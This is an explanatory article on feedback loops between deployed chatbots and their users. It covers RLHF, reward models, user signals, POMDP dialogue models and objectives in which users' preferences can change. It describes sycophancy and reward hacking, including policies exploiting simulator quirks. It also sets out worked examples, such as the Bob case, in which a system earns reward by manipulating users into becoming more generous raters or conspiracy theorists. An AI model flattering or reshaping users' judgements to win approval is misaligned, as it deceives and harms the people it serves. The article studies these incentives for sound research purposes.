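# Feedback loops between deployed dialogue systems and their users

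## How a deployed dialogue system learns from the people who use it

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most of those now in wide use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The companies that run these systems record how people respond to them and use part of the record to train later versions. This creates a feedback loop, because the users whose reactions train the next version have already been affected by the last one's replies. The loop drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company withdrew the update within days of release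 because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

Researchers described the loop earlier for recommender systems, which choose which videos or products to show. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes how users' choices become the recommender's training data, the recommender influences what users choose next, and those choices feed another round of training. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this by treating the user and the AI system as coupled systems. Each has an internal state that the other cannot see, and each receives the other's output as its input.

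Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesize in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that conversation tightens the feedback loop between a system and its users, though they have not measured this. A social media feed mostly arranges existing items, while a chatbot writes a new reply to the objection a user has just raised and can ask a question that draws out something the user had not planned to mention.

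### One turn of the loop

Developers start from a pre-trained model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. They first train it further on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward replies become more likely. The weights are the very large set of numbers that determine which reply the model produces. The rule by which the system chooses its next reply is called its policy, and for a language model the policy is the model itself.

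A small case from programming shows how the choice of reward fixes behaviour. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, imagine a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Nobody wrote a rule about when to keep quiet; it follows from three numbers. (The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated.)

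Learning from conversation is hard because most replies get no rating, and training requires scores for replies that no user has seen. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of replies and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Developers then train the dialogue model to increase that score, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta added ordinary users as a source of ratings. They labelled each chatbot reply by whether the user had reacted to it with a heart, trained a reward model to predict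 the probability of a heart, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. The developer decides how much each score counts, and that choice considerably affects the replies the system learns to give.

OpenAI says that before releasing a model, it runs automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, and finally a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the live product. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the company can attribute a reliable difference between them to the version. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

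Users' reactions supply part of the reward and also help decide which candidate the company releases. A developer that kept all user ratings out of training would still have a feedback loop if it regularly shipped the candidate users liked better, because selecting among models can push in the same direction as training. Han and colleagues describe another route, in which the company uses the reward model to predict, before any live test, how users are likely to react to a new version.

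After releasing a dialogue system, a company may train it further on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, and it excludes business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company uses consumers' chats if they have allowed it. Rating a reply with a thumbs up or down can make a conversation available for training when these settings might otherwise have excluded it. At OpenAI, a rating can send the entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

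Once developers update a model, the user reactions they have collected are reactions to its predecessor. The method Cursor used for its suggestions correctly estimates how to improve the policy only with on-policy data, meaning training data that the same version of the model produced. To get such data, developers must release each new version and record how users react. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrasted this with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and releasing a model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor shortened the whole cycle to about five hours for its coding assistant Composer. A faster cycle corrects mistakes sooner, and it also means that each version is trained on the reactions of people who have just been using a nearly identical one.

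### What a user signal records

A user signal is anything a user does that the developer records and can use for training. Signals are explicit when the user means to rate something, and implicit when the user acts for another reason and the developer infers a rating from the act. Researchers draw this line in different places. Han and colleagues call even a heart reaction implicit, presumably because nobody asked the user for a judgement.

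| Signal | Usual reading | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | | |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one reply | The reason, and the view of everyone who did not click |
| Heart or similar reaction | Pleasure in the reply | Whether the reply was true or useful |
| Written feedback | A specific complaint or compliment | Faults the user did not notice |
| **Implicit** | | |
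| Continuing the conversation | Interest | Whether the user is satisfied, confused or still waiting for an answer |
| Rephrasing or correcting | Dissatisfaction | Whether the model erred or the request was unclear |
| Keeping an edit | The work was acceptable | Whether it is correct, and whether anyone checked |
| Returning later | The product is useful | Habit, loneliness, lack of alternatives, and which reply (if any) brought the person back |

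Follow-up messages carry the most information, since they can include the reason for a complaint. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts feedback into one positive class, praise, and four negative ones: the user rephrases the request, says the reply is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing. A person who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is asking for a better plot and also reporting a fault in the last one. Liu and colleagues point out that users sometimes praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so training the model to do more of what earns praise would teach it to comply with such requests.

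A sincere correction may not show how the system should treat other people. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That is a reason to change the recipe for this person, but not to give everybody vegan recipes. The researchers therefore filter out such remarks by asking whether the correction would apply to every future user with the same question.

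Whether users return is the most ambiguous signal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and that it cares more about whether they leave having done what they came for than about time spent. No button records whether they did what they came for. Li and colleagues observe that if somebody grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. A log of visits would look much the same in each case.

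### Sycophancy and reward hacking

All these signals are proxies for qualities the developer cannot measure directly. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has to represent accuracy, relevance, fairness, empathy and whatever else people value in an answer. A system trained to raise the rating may do so without improving those qualities.

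Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation encourages this because a reward model is most reliable on replies like those in its training data. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual replies, where the score can stop reflecting quality. Reward hacking can also occur without flattery or conversation. For example, a coding model rewarded for simple code may learn to split its work into absurdly small functions.

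Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of later consequences. It also cites a popular later definition by Sharma and colleagues, which covers answers that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. Researchers have measured quite different behaviours as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) list agreement with false statements, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, support for a user's political views, and failure to question how a user has framed a request for advice. Only the first can be checked against a known correct answer, so claims about more or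 less sycophancy depend heavily on which behaviour the researcher counted.

Sycophancy and reward hacking overlap but are not the same. When people rate agreement highly and training therefore produces a model that agrees too much, reward hacking has caused the sycophancy. But a developer can also make a chatbot sycophantic with one line of instructions and no reward. The two terms also use different standards, since reward hacking is a departure from what the designers wanted and sycophancy is a failure towards the user. If a designer wanted only high ratings, a model that earned them through sycophancy would not be reward hacking by that designer's standard.

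### Three loops at three speeds

Li and colleagues distinguish three processes that people often conflate when they say a chatbot "learns" from its users: adapting to the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's weights. Each is part of a feedback loop that runs at its own speed. A hypothetical user, Marta, can take part in all three loops.

**Within one conversation**, the loop takes seconds or minutes and the model's weights stay fixed. The user influences later replies through the context, which is the conversation so far. Suppose Marta asks whether she was wrong to quarrel with her sister about selling their mother's flat, and the reply takes her side. Her next message asserts that her sister has always been selfish. That sentence is now part of the context, and the following reply starts from it. Dohnány and colleagues describe this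 process, in which a chatbot's reply strengthens a user's belief, the user expresses it more firmly, and the firmer version influences the next reply.

**Across one user's conversations**, the loop runs over days or months, partly through memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the software summarises each session when it ends, updates a stored profile of the user, and inserts the profile and recent summaries into the model's instructions when the next session starts. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a person who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Here too the weights do not change. Memory only adds text to the model's input, and a mistaken note persists as easily as a useful one. Three weeks after the quarrel, Marta asks for help with her birthday guest list, and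 the chatbot, supplied with a note about a selfish sister, suggests not inviting the sister.

The other part of this loop is the change in Marta. She has come to trust the chatbot, now habitually consults it before calling a friend, and perhaps checks its advice less than she used to. Switching off the memory feature would not undo these changes.

**Across model versions**, the loop usually takes weeks or months, and it is the only one that changes the weights. Marta's thumbs-up on the reply that took her side has almost no effect alone, but combined with many similar clicks, it can train a reward model to score side-taking a little higher. The next version then takes sides a little more readily with everyone, including people who have never rated anything. The slower loops also use data from the quicker ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that for personal accounts, the company may use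 both chats and remembered information to improve its models when the user's settings permit. By the time Marta rates the new version, she has used the old one for months. If her idea of a good answer has shifted in that time, her new rating partly reflects the earlier system's influence.

The loop can also help users. If the first reply had asked what the sister said, Marta might have called her sister again, and a thumbs-up for that reply would have made the next version more likely to ask such questions. Whether the loop helps or harms users depends on the training objective and on the system's behavior in deployment, which are easy to confuse. The objective determines which reactions add to the reward, over how long a period, and whether reward increases when a user changes in a way that makes later approval easier to win. The system's behavior affects people whose beliefs and habits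 the developer never observes directly. An objective that scores single replies doesn't measure Marta's opinion of her sister a month later, but the replies may still change it. If the objective rewards the system when she comes back, it creates an incentive to influence her, though the system may never learn to act on it.

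## A conversation as states, observations and actions

Researchers write down a dialogue system's training objective in a framework much older than language models, the Markov decision process (MDP). It describes a system that makes a series of choices, and it has five parts:

- a set of states s, the possible conditions of the world;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
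- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ the next. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and at γ = 0 it counts for nothing. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in the objective. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from earlier in the conversation that still matters.

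A dialogue system has to infer what a user wants from what the user says. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore treats the state as hidden. It adds a set of observations o, observation probabilities P(o | s′, a), and an initial belief b₀, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states before the conversation starts. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews more than a decade of work with this model. Researchers adopted it partly because speech recognisers in cars and public places got 15% to 30% of words wrong, so a system could not be sure even of what the user had said.

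After each action and observation, the system updates its belief state b with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the new state from the old belief and the action just taken. The factor P(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and η rescales the results to add up to 1. The policy chooses an action based on the whole distribution, so a system can act differently when it is 60% sure of something than when it is 95% sure.

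*Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018) treats the belief state as the state of an ordinary MDP. The system always has access to its own belief, so the new problem has no hidden state and standard learning methods apply. The later language-model versions do something similar with the text of the conversation.

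### The spoken-dialogue model

A POMDP for booking restaurants could easily have more than ten billion states, far too many to list. Williams and Young, in a 2007 paper, made the problem smaller by splitting the state into the user's goal g, the user's last act u (what the user actually said, as opposed to what the recogniser heard), and the dialogue history h. The belief update then needs four separate models:

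- P(o | u′), how often the recogniser produces o when the user has said u′;
- P(u′ | g′, a), what a user with goal g′ tends to say after system action a;
- P(g′ | g, a), how the goal changes from one turn to the next;
- P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a), how the record of the conversation grows.

The usual reward subtracts 1 point for every turn and adds 20 if the system gives the user the right information. This reward is partly a proxy for user satisfaction. Young and colleagues describe the PARADISE evaluation method, which uses regression to predict users' satisfaction ratings from measurable features of a dialogue. Task success and dialogue length usually predicted the ratings best, so designers trained systems to succeed quickly.

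Suppose a caller wants either an Italian or an Indian restaurant, and the system starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The recogniser outputs "Italian" with probability 0.7 if the caller wants Italian food and 0.2 if the caller wants Indian. When the recogniser outputs "Italian", the system multiplies each starting belief by the matching probability, which gives 0.35 for Italian and 0.10 for Indian. It then divides each result by their total, 0.45, which raises its belief in Italian to 0.78.

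If the system recommends an Italian restaurant now, its expected score is 0.78 × 20, or about 15.6 points. It could instead ask "Did you want Italian?" If it recognizes the answer correctly 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the belief in Italian to 0.97, while a "no" lowers it to 0.28 and makes Indian the better recommendation. Following the answer therefore raises the chance of recommending the right restaurant from 0.78 to 0.90. This adds 2.4 points to the expected score, and the extra turn subtracts 1.

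A system with a horizon of one action would never ask, because it would compare 15.6 points for recommending with −1 for asking and ignore the benefit of a question, which arrives one turn later. With a longer horizon and a limit of one question, the system asks whenever its belief in the likelier goal is below 0.85, where the expected gain from asking equals the penalty. If it may ask again, it should do so after a "no", because a belief of 0.72 in Indian still leaves enough doubt to justify another turn.

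The sign of the per-turn reward depends on what the designer wants from the conversation. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, 2020) describes work on Alana, a social chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, where the aim was to keep a natural and engaging conversation going for as long as possible. Shalyminov trained the component that ranked its candidate replies to predict how long the dialogue would last, and it did as well as one trained on human ratings. If the restaurant system earned 1 point per turn instead of losing 1, it would gain by asking about Italian food even when it was certain of the answer.

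### A goal the system can learn but cannot change

In the restaurant example, the caller wants the same food throughout, so P(g′ | g, a) equals 1 when g′ is the same as g and 0 otherwise, whatever the system does. Young and colleagues report that designers normally assumed a constant goal in one of the main families of systems, and they consider this assumption reasonable for many applications. They also criticise a method for learning user models because it requires a constant goal, which they call unsuitable for many real dialogues.

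Because the caller's goal is fixed, the average belief after the confirming question equals the belief before it. The caller answers "yes" about 72% of the time, which raises the belief in Italian to 0.97, and "no" 28% of the time, which lowers it to 0.28. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these average 0.78, the original belief. The question can make the system surer of what callers want without changing how many of them want Italian food.

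Now suppose the system remarks that the local Indian restaurant is poor, and this persuades one in five callers who wanted Indian food to prefer Italian. P(g′ | g, a) for a change from Indian to Italian is now 0.2, so the belief in Italian rises from 0.78 to 0.82 before the caller says anything more. If success means matching the goal the caller has after the remark, the remark is worth almost a point. The POMDP can therefore represent influence on users, but designers excluded it by the numbers they chose for one of the four models.

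Some designers did let users' goals change. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (Lison, 2013) modelled people who told a small robot where to walk and what to carry. In the model, the user's next intention depended on the previous one, the context and the robot's last action. Lison suggests that a designer could build in the knowledge that asking for clarification is unlikely to change what the user wants. The model was meant to help the robot follow changing instructions correctly. However, if the system's actions can affect the user's goal, the system could earn reward by changing that goal as well as by meeting it.

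### Why researchers built simulated users

Learning a policy by trial and error took many conversations, about 100,000 for a tourist-information system, according to Young and colleagues. Researchers could not find enough people willing to talk to a half-trained system, so they built user simulators, programs that play the user during training or testing. An early simulator usually exchanged abstract labels with the system, such as "inform: food = Italian", and a separate error model corrupted the simulator's messages to imitate faulty speech recognition.

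Researchers generally built simulators from recorded conversations. Lison used eight sessions, totalling about 50 minutes, in which a human expert secretly controlled the robot. From the annotated recordings he estimated how users' intentions changed and what they said, and the system then trained on the resulting simulator.

Tests with simulated users supported the POMDP approach. In one comparison that Young and colleagues reproduce, with 5,000 simulated dialogues at each level of recognition error, a conventional hand-written system did as well as two belief-tracking systems when errors were rare but fell behind as errors increased. A trained policy also did better than a hand-written policy using the same beliefs. Trials with real callers to a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh provided some further support, as POMDP systems succeeded more often than the conventional system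 at comparable rates of speech-recognition error.

But a policy that earned a high reward from a simulator could do badly with people. Young and colleagues warn that training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator". For example, if a simulated caller accepted any restaurant after a third offer, training could produce a policy that always made three offers. This is reward hacking, and testing on the same simulator would not reveal it. Researchers sometimes trained on one simulator and tested on another, which exposes quirks that the two do not share but not assumptions common to both, such as a fixed goal.

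The simulators also left out most of what matters for a feedback loop, because they reproduced how people had answered an earlier system and could not show how the same people would answer after months of using the new one. Young and colleagues considered training a simulator by reinforcement learning, with its own policy and reward, but thought the main obstacle was the lack of a sufficiently detailed reward function for the user. Researchers could define a completed booking but had no comparable formula for what a person wanted from the whole conversation.

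### Training on one reply at a time

Developers use a reward model for requests such as advice, which lack the clear test of success that finding a bus has. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) tried this on the older kind of system. Rojas-Barahona trained a neural network to predict the quality ratings, from 1 to 5, that annotators had given to 400 conversations with the Pittsburgh bus service. She kept the penalty of 1 per turn but replaced the 20 points for success with 5 × (q − 1), where q is the predicted rating, so that a predicted rating of 5 still earned 20 points.

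On the harder version of the bus task, simulated users got the right information in 97% of conversations with the learned reward and 81% with the standard one. The learned reward also led to shorter conversations. On a different task, finding restaurants in Cambridge, simulated users succeeded in 44% of conversations with the learned reward and 99% with the standard one, though these results varied widely between runs. The network had learned to recognize good conversations about buses, and its predictions transferred poorly to restaurants.

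Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses a learned reward. In its single-turn form, the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole reply y. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over a collection of prompts and the replies the model writes to them. Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the original model before this stage of training, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from it. If the new model writes a reply 20 times as often as the original did, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that reply is about 0.3. Averaged over the model's replies, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

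The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, when Marta wrote about the quarrel with her sister, the original model was equally likely to take her side or ask what the sister had said. If the reward model scores taking her side 0.2 points higher, the best policy takes her side 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and 60% of the time with β = 0.5. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model strongly favour one reply. The penalty applies only to the model's departure from the original, so it does not limit how much the replies influence the user.

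"Single-turn" means that the objective scores only the next reply, although the prompt can contain many earlier turns of a conversation. The reply does not affect which prompt the training program draws next from its collection. In MDP terms, there is a reward but no transition to a later state. A clarifying question like the one in the restaurant example earns a high score only if the reward model has learned to reward such questions, because the objective does not include the better recommendation that follows.

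### Training on whole conversations

In multi-turn training, the model's reply affects the user's next message. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state s as the whole conversation up to the user's latest message, and the action a as a complete reply. The user is part of the environment, which responds with a new message x′ drawn from P(x′ | s, a). The reward can be anything measurable, such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. It may be zero until the last turn, in which case the training method has to estimate how much each earlier reply contributed to the final reward.

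Researchers assign credit to individual turns in several ways. *UserRL* (2025) compares giving every turn an equal reward with giving each turn the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. If only the last of three turns earns a point and γ is 0.9, the second method credits the turns with 0.81, 0.9 and 1. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an additional model to predict a conversation's outcome, uses it to estimate how much each reply contributed, and divides the final reward in proportion to those estimates. In one maths-tutoring conversation, the largest share went to the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity in the student's question. Like the restaurant system's confirming question, this reply was valuable because of what it made possible later.

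Jiang and colleagues learn from deployment instead of from a simulated user. A company releases the current policy to some users, perhaps in an A/B test lasting days or weeks, and records complete conversations and their outcomes. It then trains a model to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected after reply a in conversation s if the current policy continues. It runs ordinary single-turn training with Q in place of the usual reward model, releases the result, and starts again. Training still handles one reply at a time, but each reply's score now includes its expected consequences for the rest of the conversation.

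The horizon of an objective therefore depends on what the score predicts, and cannot be inferred from the name of the training method. A reward model that predicts an annotator's opinion of one reply has a horizon of one reply. If a developer trained the same model to predict whether the user comes back tomorrow, it would give higher scores to replies that bring people back. The distinction matters in practice because live products, including Meta's chat characters, use single-turn training.

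Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have an average Q at least as high as the old policy's in every state, the new policy's overall reward is at least as high too. The proof assumes that both policies face the same users, with the same P(x′ | s, a). In their experiments, the method did better than single-turn and multi-turn alternatives in six kinds of negotiation, with a fixed language model playing the other side. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover users who respond differently in the third round because of what happened to them in the first two.

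Other recent work restores the hidden state, so the system again has to discover the user's goal, as the restaurant systems did twenty years earlier. Wang and colleagues combine the visible conversation with a hidden user goal, and a language model plays the user. In the tutoring task, this simulated student holds a complete maths problem and reveals it bit by bit. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a system to ask questions before it begins a long piece of research, since a misunderstanding could waste half an hour of computing. They state that the user's intent is fixed throughout the dialogue and hidden from the system. Their reward for a question depends on how closely it matches something the user wants but has not said, and it falls if the system repeats itself or asks several things at once.

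*MIMESIS* (2026) uses a simulated user trained on user behaviour and keeps it frozen while the dialogue system learns. The system reads the simulated user's messages as part of the conversation, but training adjusts the system only for its own words. The simulated user's responses can vary with the conversation, but it does not learn from one conversation to the next.

In a smaller group of models, the hidden user state can change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) is a benchmark in which what the user wants changes from turn to turn and the system has to keep up. In *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a counselling system also models how its own actions will change the user's hidden state. It maintains a belief about that state and chooses replies partly to learn about the user and partly to bring about a good outcome.

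The reward can also come from change in the user. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on emotional support, tracks a simulated user's emotional and cognitive state and rewards the system for improving both, with weights that depend on what the user currently needs. The improvements across all turns add up to the final state minus the starting state, because the states in between cancel. The starting state is fixed in advance, so the system is in effect trained to make the final state as good as possible. The reward does not depend on whether the improvement lasts beyond the final turn.

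| Version | State | Observation | Action | Reward | Horizon | Can the user change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken-dialogue POMDP | Goal, last user act, history | Speech recogniser's output | A dialogue act, such as confirming | −1 per turn, +20 for success | Whole dialogue | Usually not; the goal is fixed |
| Single-turn training from human feedback | Prompt, with any earlier turns | Same as the state | One whole reply | Reward-model score minus drift penalty | One reply | Not represented |
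| Multi-turn MDP | Conversation so far | Same as the state | One whole reply | An outcome, such as a purchase | Rest of the conversation | Only as far as the conversation shows it |
| Multi-turn POMDP with a fixed goal | Conversation and hidden goal | Conversation so far | A reply or question | Quality of the result, or information gained | Whole conversation, or one question | No; the user only reveals more |
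| Emotional-support training | Conversation and simulated mental state | Conversation so far | One whole reply | Improvement in the simulated state | Whole conversation | Yes, until the conversation ends |

Even in the last row, the change is in how the user feels. *MICA* (2026), another system for emotional support, builds on a training environment in which one component plays the user, a second controls how the user's feelings develop, and a third judges the system's replies. The simulated user can become calmer or more distressed without changing the judge's standards. With real users, the person whose state changes is often also the one who clicks the thumbs-up, so a model of that situation has to let the standards change too.

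All of these objectives also count rewards only up to the end of a conversation. The starting state of the next conversation is drawn from a distribution that training treats as fixed. Marta's growing trust in the chatbot changes that distribution, but no reward in her earlier conversations depended on that change.

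## Which changes in the user a training objective rewards

As Marta's trust in the chatbot grows, she may start giving high ratings to replies she would once have found glib. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model in which a user's standard of judgement can change, including as a result of the system's own actions.

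A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a user state θ to an ordinary MDP. This state covers whatever in a person affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the user from θ to θ′ as well as changing the world from s to s′. Each user state also has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

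Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as whatever a good reward-learning method would produce from a person's feedback while they are in state θ. R_θ includes passing moods and mistaken beliefs as well as settled preferences, since present methods cannot separate them. Even this definition may assume that people's ratings are more consistent than they are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that some ratings depend more on how the researcher asks than on any lasting state of the rater, though the texts were unfamiliar and people might hold views about their own lives more firmly.

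### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each action as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

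Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system's reward at each step is the score he gives. The first conspiracy theory it shows him earns −100 and each later one earns +100, while doing nothing earns 10 per step. With a horizon of two steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With a horizon of three steps, showing them earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist becomes the best policy.

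If every step is scored by Bob's initial judgement, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gets a total reward of −300, and the best policy is not to influence him. If his final judgement is used instead, the total is +300, because by then he approves of all the conspiracy theories, including the first. Influencing him then gets a higher reward even with a horizon of one step: 100, compared with 10 for not influencing him.

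Whether a system has influenced a user depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. The natural evolution of θ is the probability distribution over sequences of user states under inaction, and a policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy for that objective influences the user. Inaction is easy to define in Bob's case but harder to define for a chatbot, because without the chatbot Marta might have called a friend, brooded alone or asked a different chatbot.

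A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every state the user could reach. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them. Designers could treat θ as part of the state, as the restaurant model treats the caller's goal, but they would still have to decide which user states' scores to add up.

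### Whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues use the term real-time reward for scoring each step as the user would in her state at that step. This method adds up scores from different states as if they shared a scale, though it seems natural to let the person living through a moment judge it. In one example, a user in her original state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and in her influenced state she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, yet over two steps inaction scores 10, while influencing her once and then stopping scores 25. A chatbot trained on ratings could gain in the same way when users become more generous raters, even if they would have preferred different replies all along.

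One possible defense of real-time reward is that if Bob truly objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty of −100 is too small and should grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may raise his penalty to get his way, the converted Bob may raise his reward in response, and each could keep raising his number indefinitely.

If an objective judges every outcome by the user's initial preferences, the system gains nothing by making him a more generous judge, but it can lock those preferences in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. The optimal policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and converts him again if he returns to his natural state. Retraining on his newer preferences may not help, because by then he may just repeat the old ones. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained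 on what a patient approved of at the start could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

A system trained on a user's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though poetry would make him unhappy. By his initial standards, the best policy encourages him to write. This turns him into someone who dislikes being a poet, and the policy keeps encouraging him even though he now scores each step at −10.

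A system could instead keep updating its estimate of what the user wants. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on learning reward functions online, warns that even a standard procedure, updating a prior belief on evidence, can let the system manipulate what it learns.

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rate a reply after reading all of it. This resembles final reward, in which the user judges everything from their state at the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy. Training rewards any means of winning the annotator's approval by the end of the reply, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving things out.

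For a chatbot trained on whole conversations, the timing of the rating affects which objective the training resembles. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply is close to real-time reward, and a single rating at the end is close to final reward. A reward model fitted to what the user wanted beforehand, then used throughout a long conversation, is close to initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, r(t; θ) is the score that a user in state θ gives to step t. The user's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. P₀ is a probability calculated as if the system took no action. Under each objective, training maximises the expected value of the formula shown.

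| Objective | Formula | Practice it resembles | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(t; θₜ) | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Rewards changing users into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(t; θ_H) | Standard training from human feedback, with each word fragment as a step | Ignores any objection the user had before the change |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(t; θ₀) | Learning a reward model once, then training on long conversations | Lock-in, and possible misery for the later user |
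| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(t; θ) | Path-specific objectives, explained below | Gives up on improving how users would have developed anyway, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave the natural evolution of θ unchanged | None; a new proposal | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(t; θₜ), one step at a time | Recommenders that predict the next click; standard training from human feedback, with each reply as a step | Ignores delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
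| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(t; θ*), for a chosen state θ* | Correcting people's feedback for cognitive biases | Somebody must choose θ*, and training may still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no θ scores below inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | None; a new proposal | Often only inaction qualifies |

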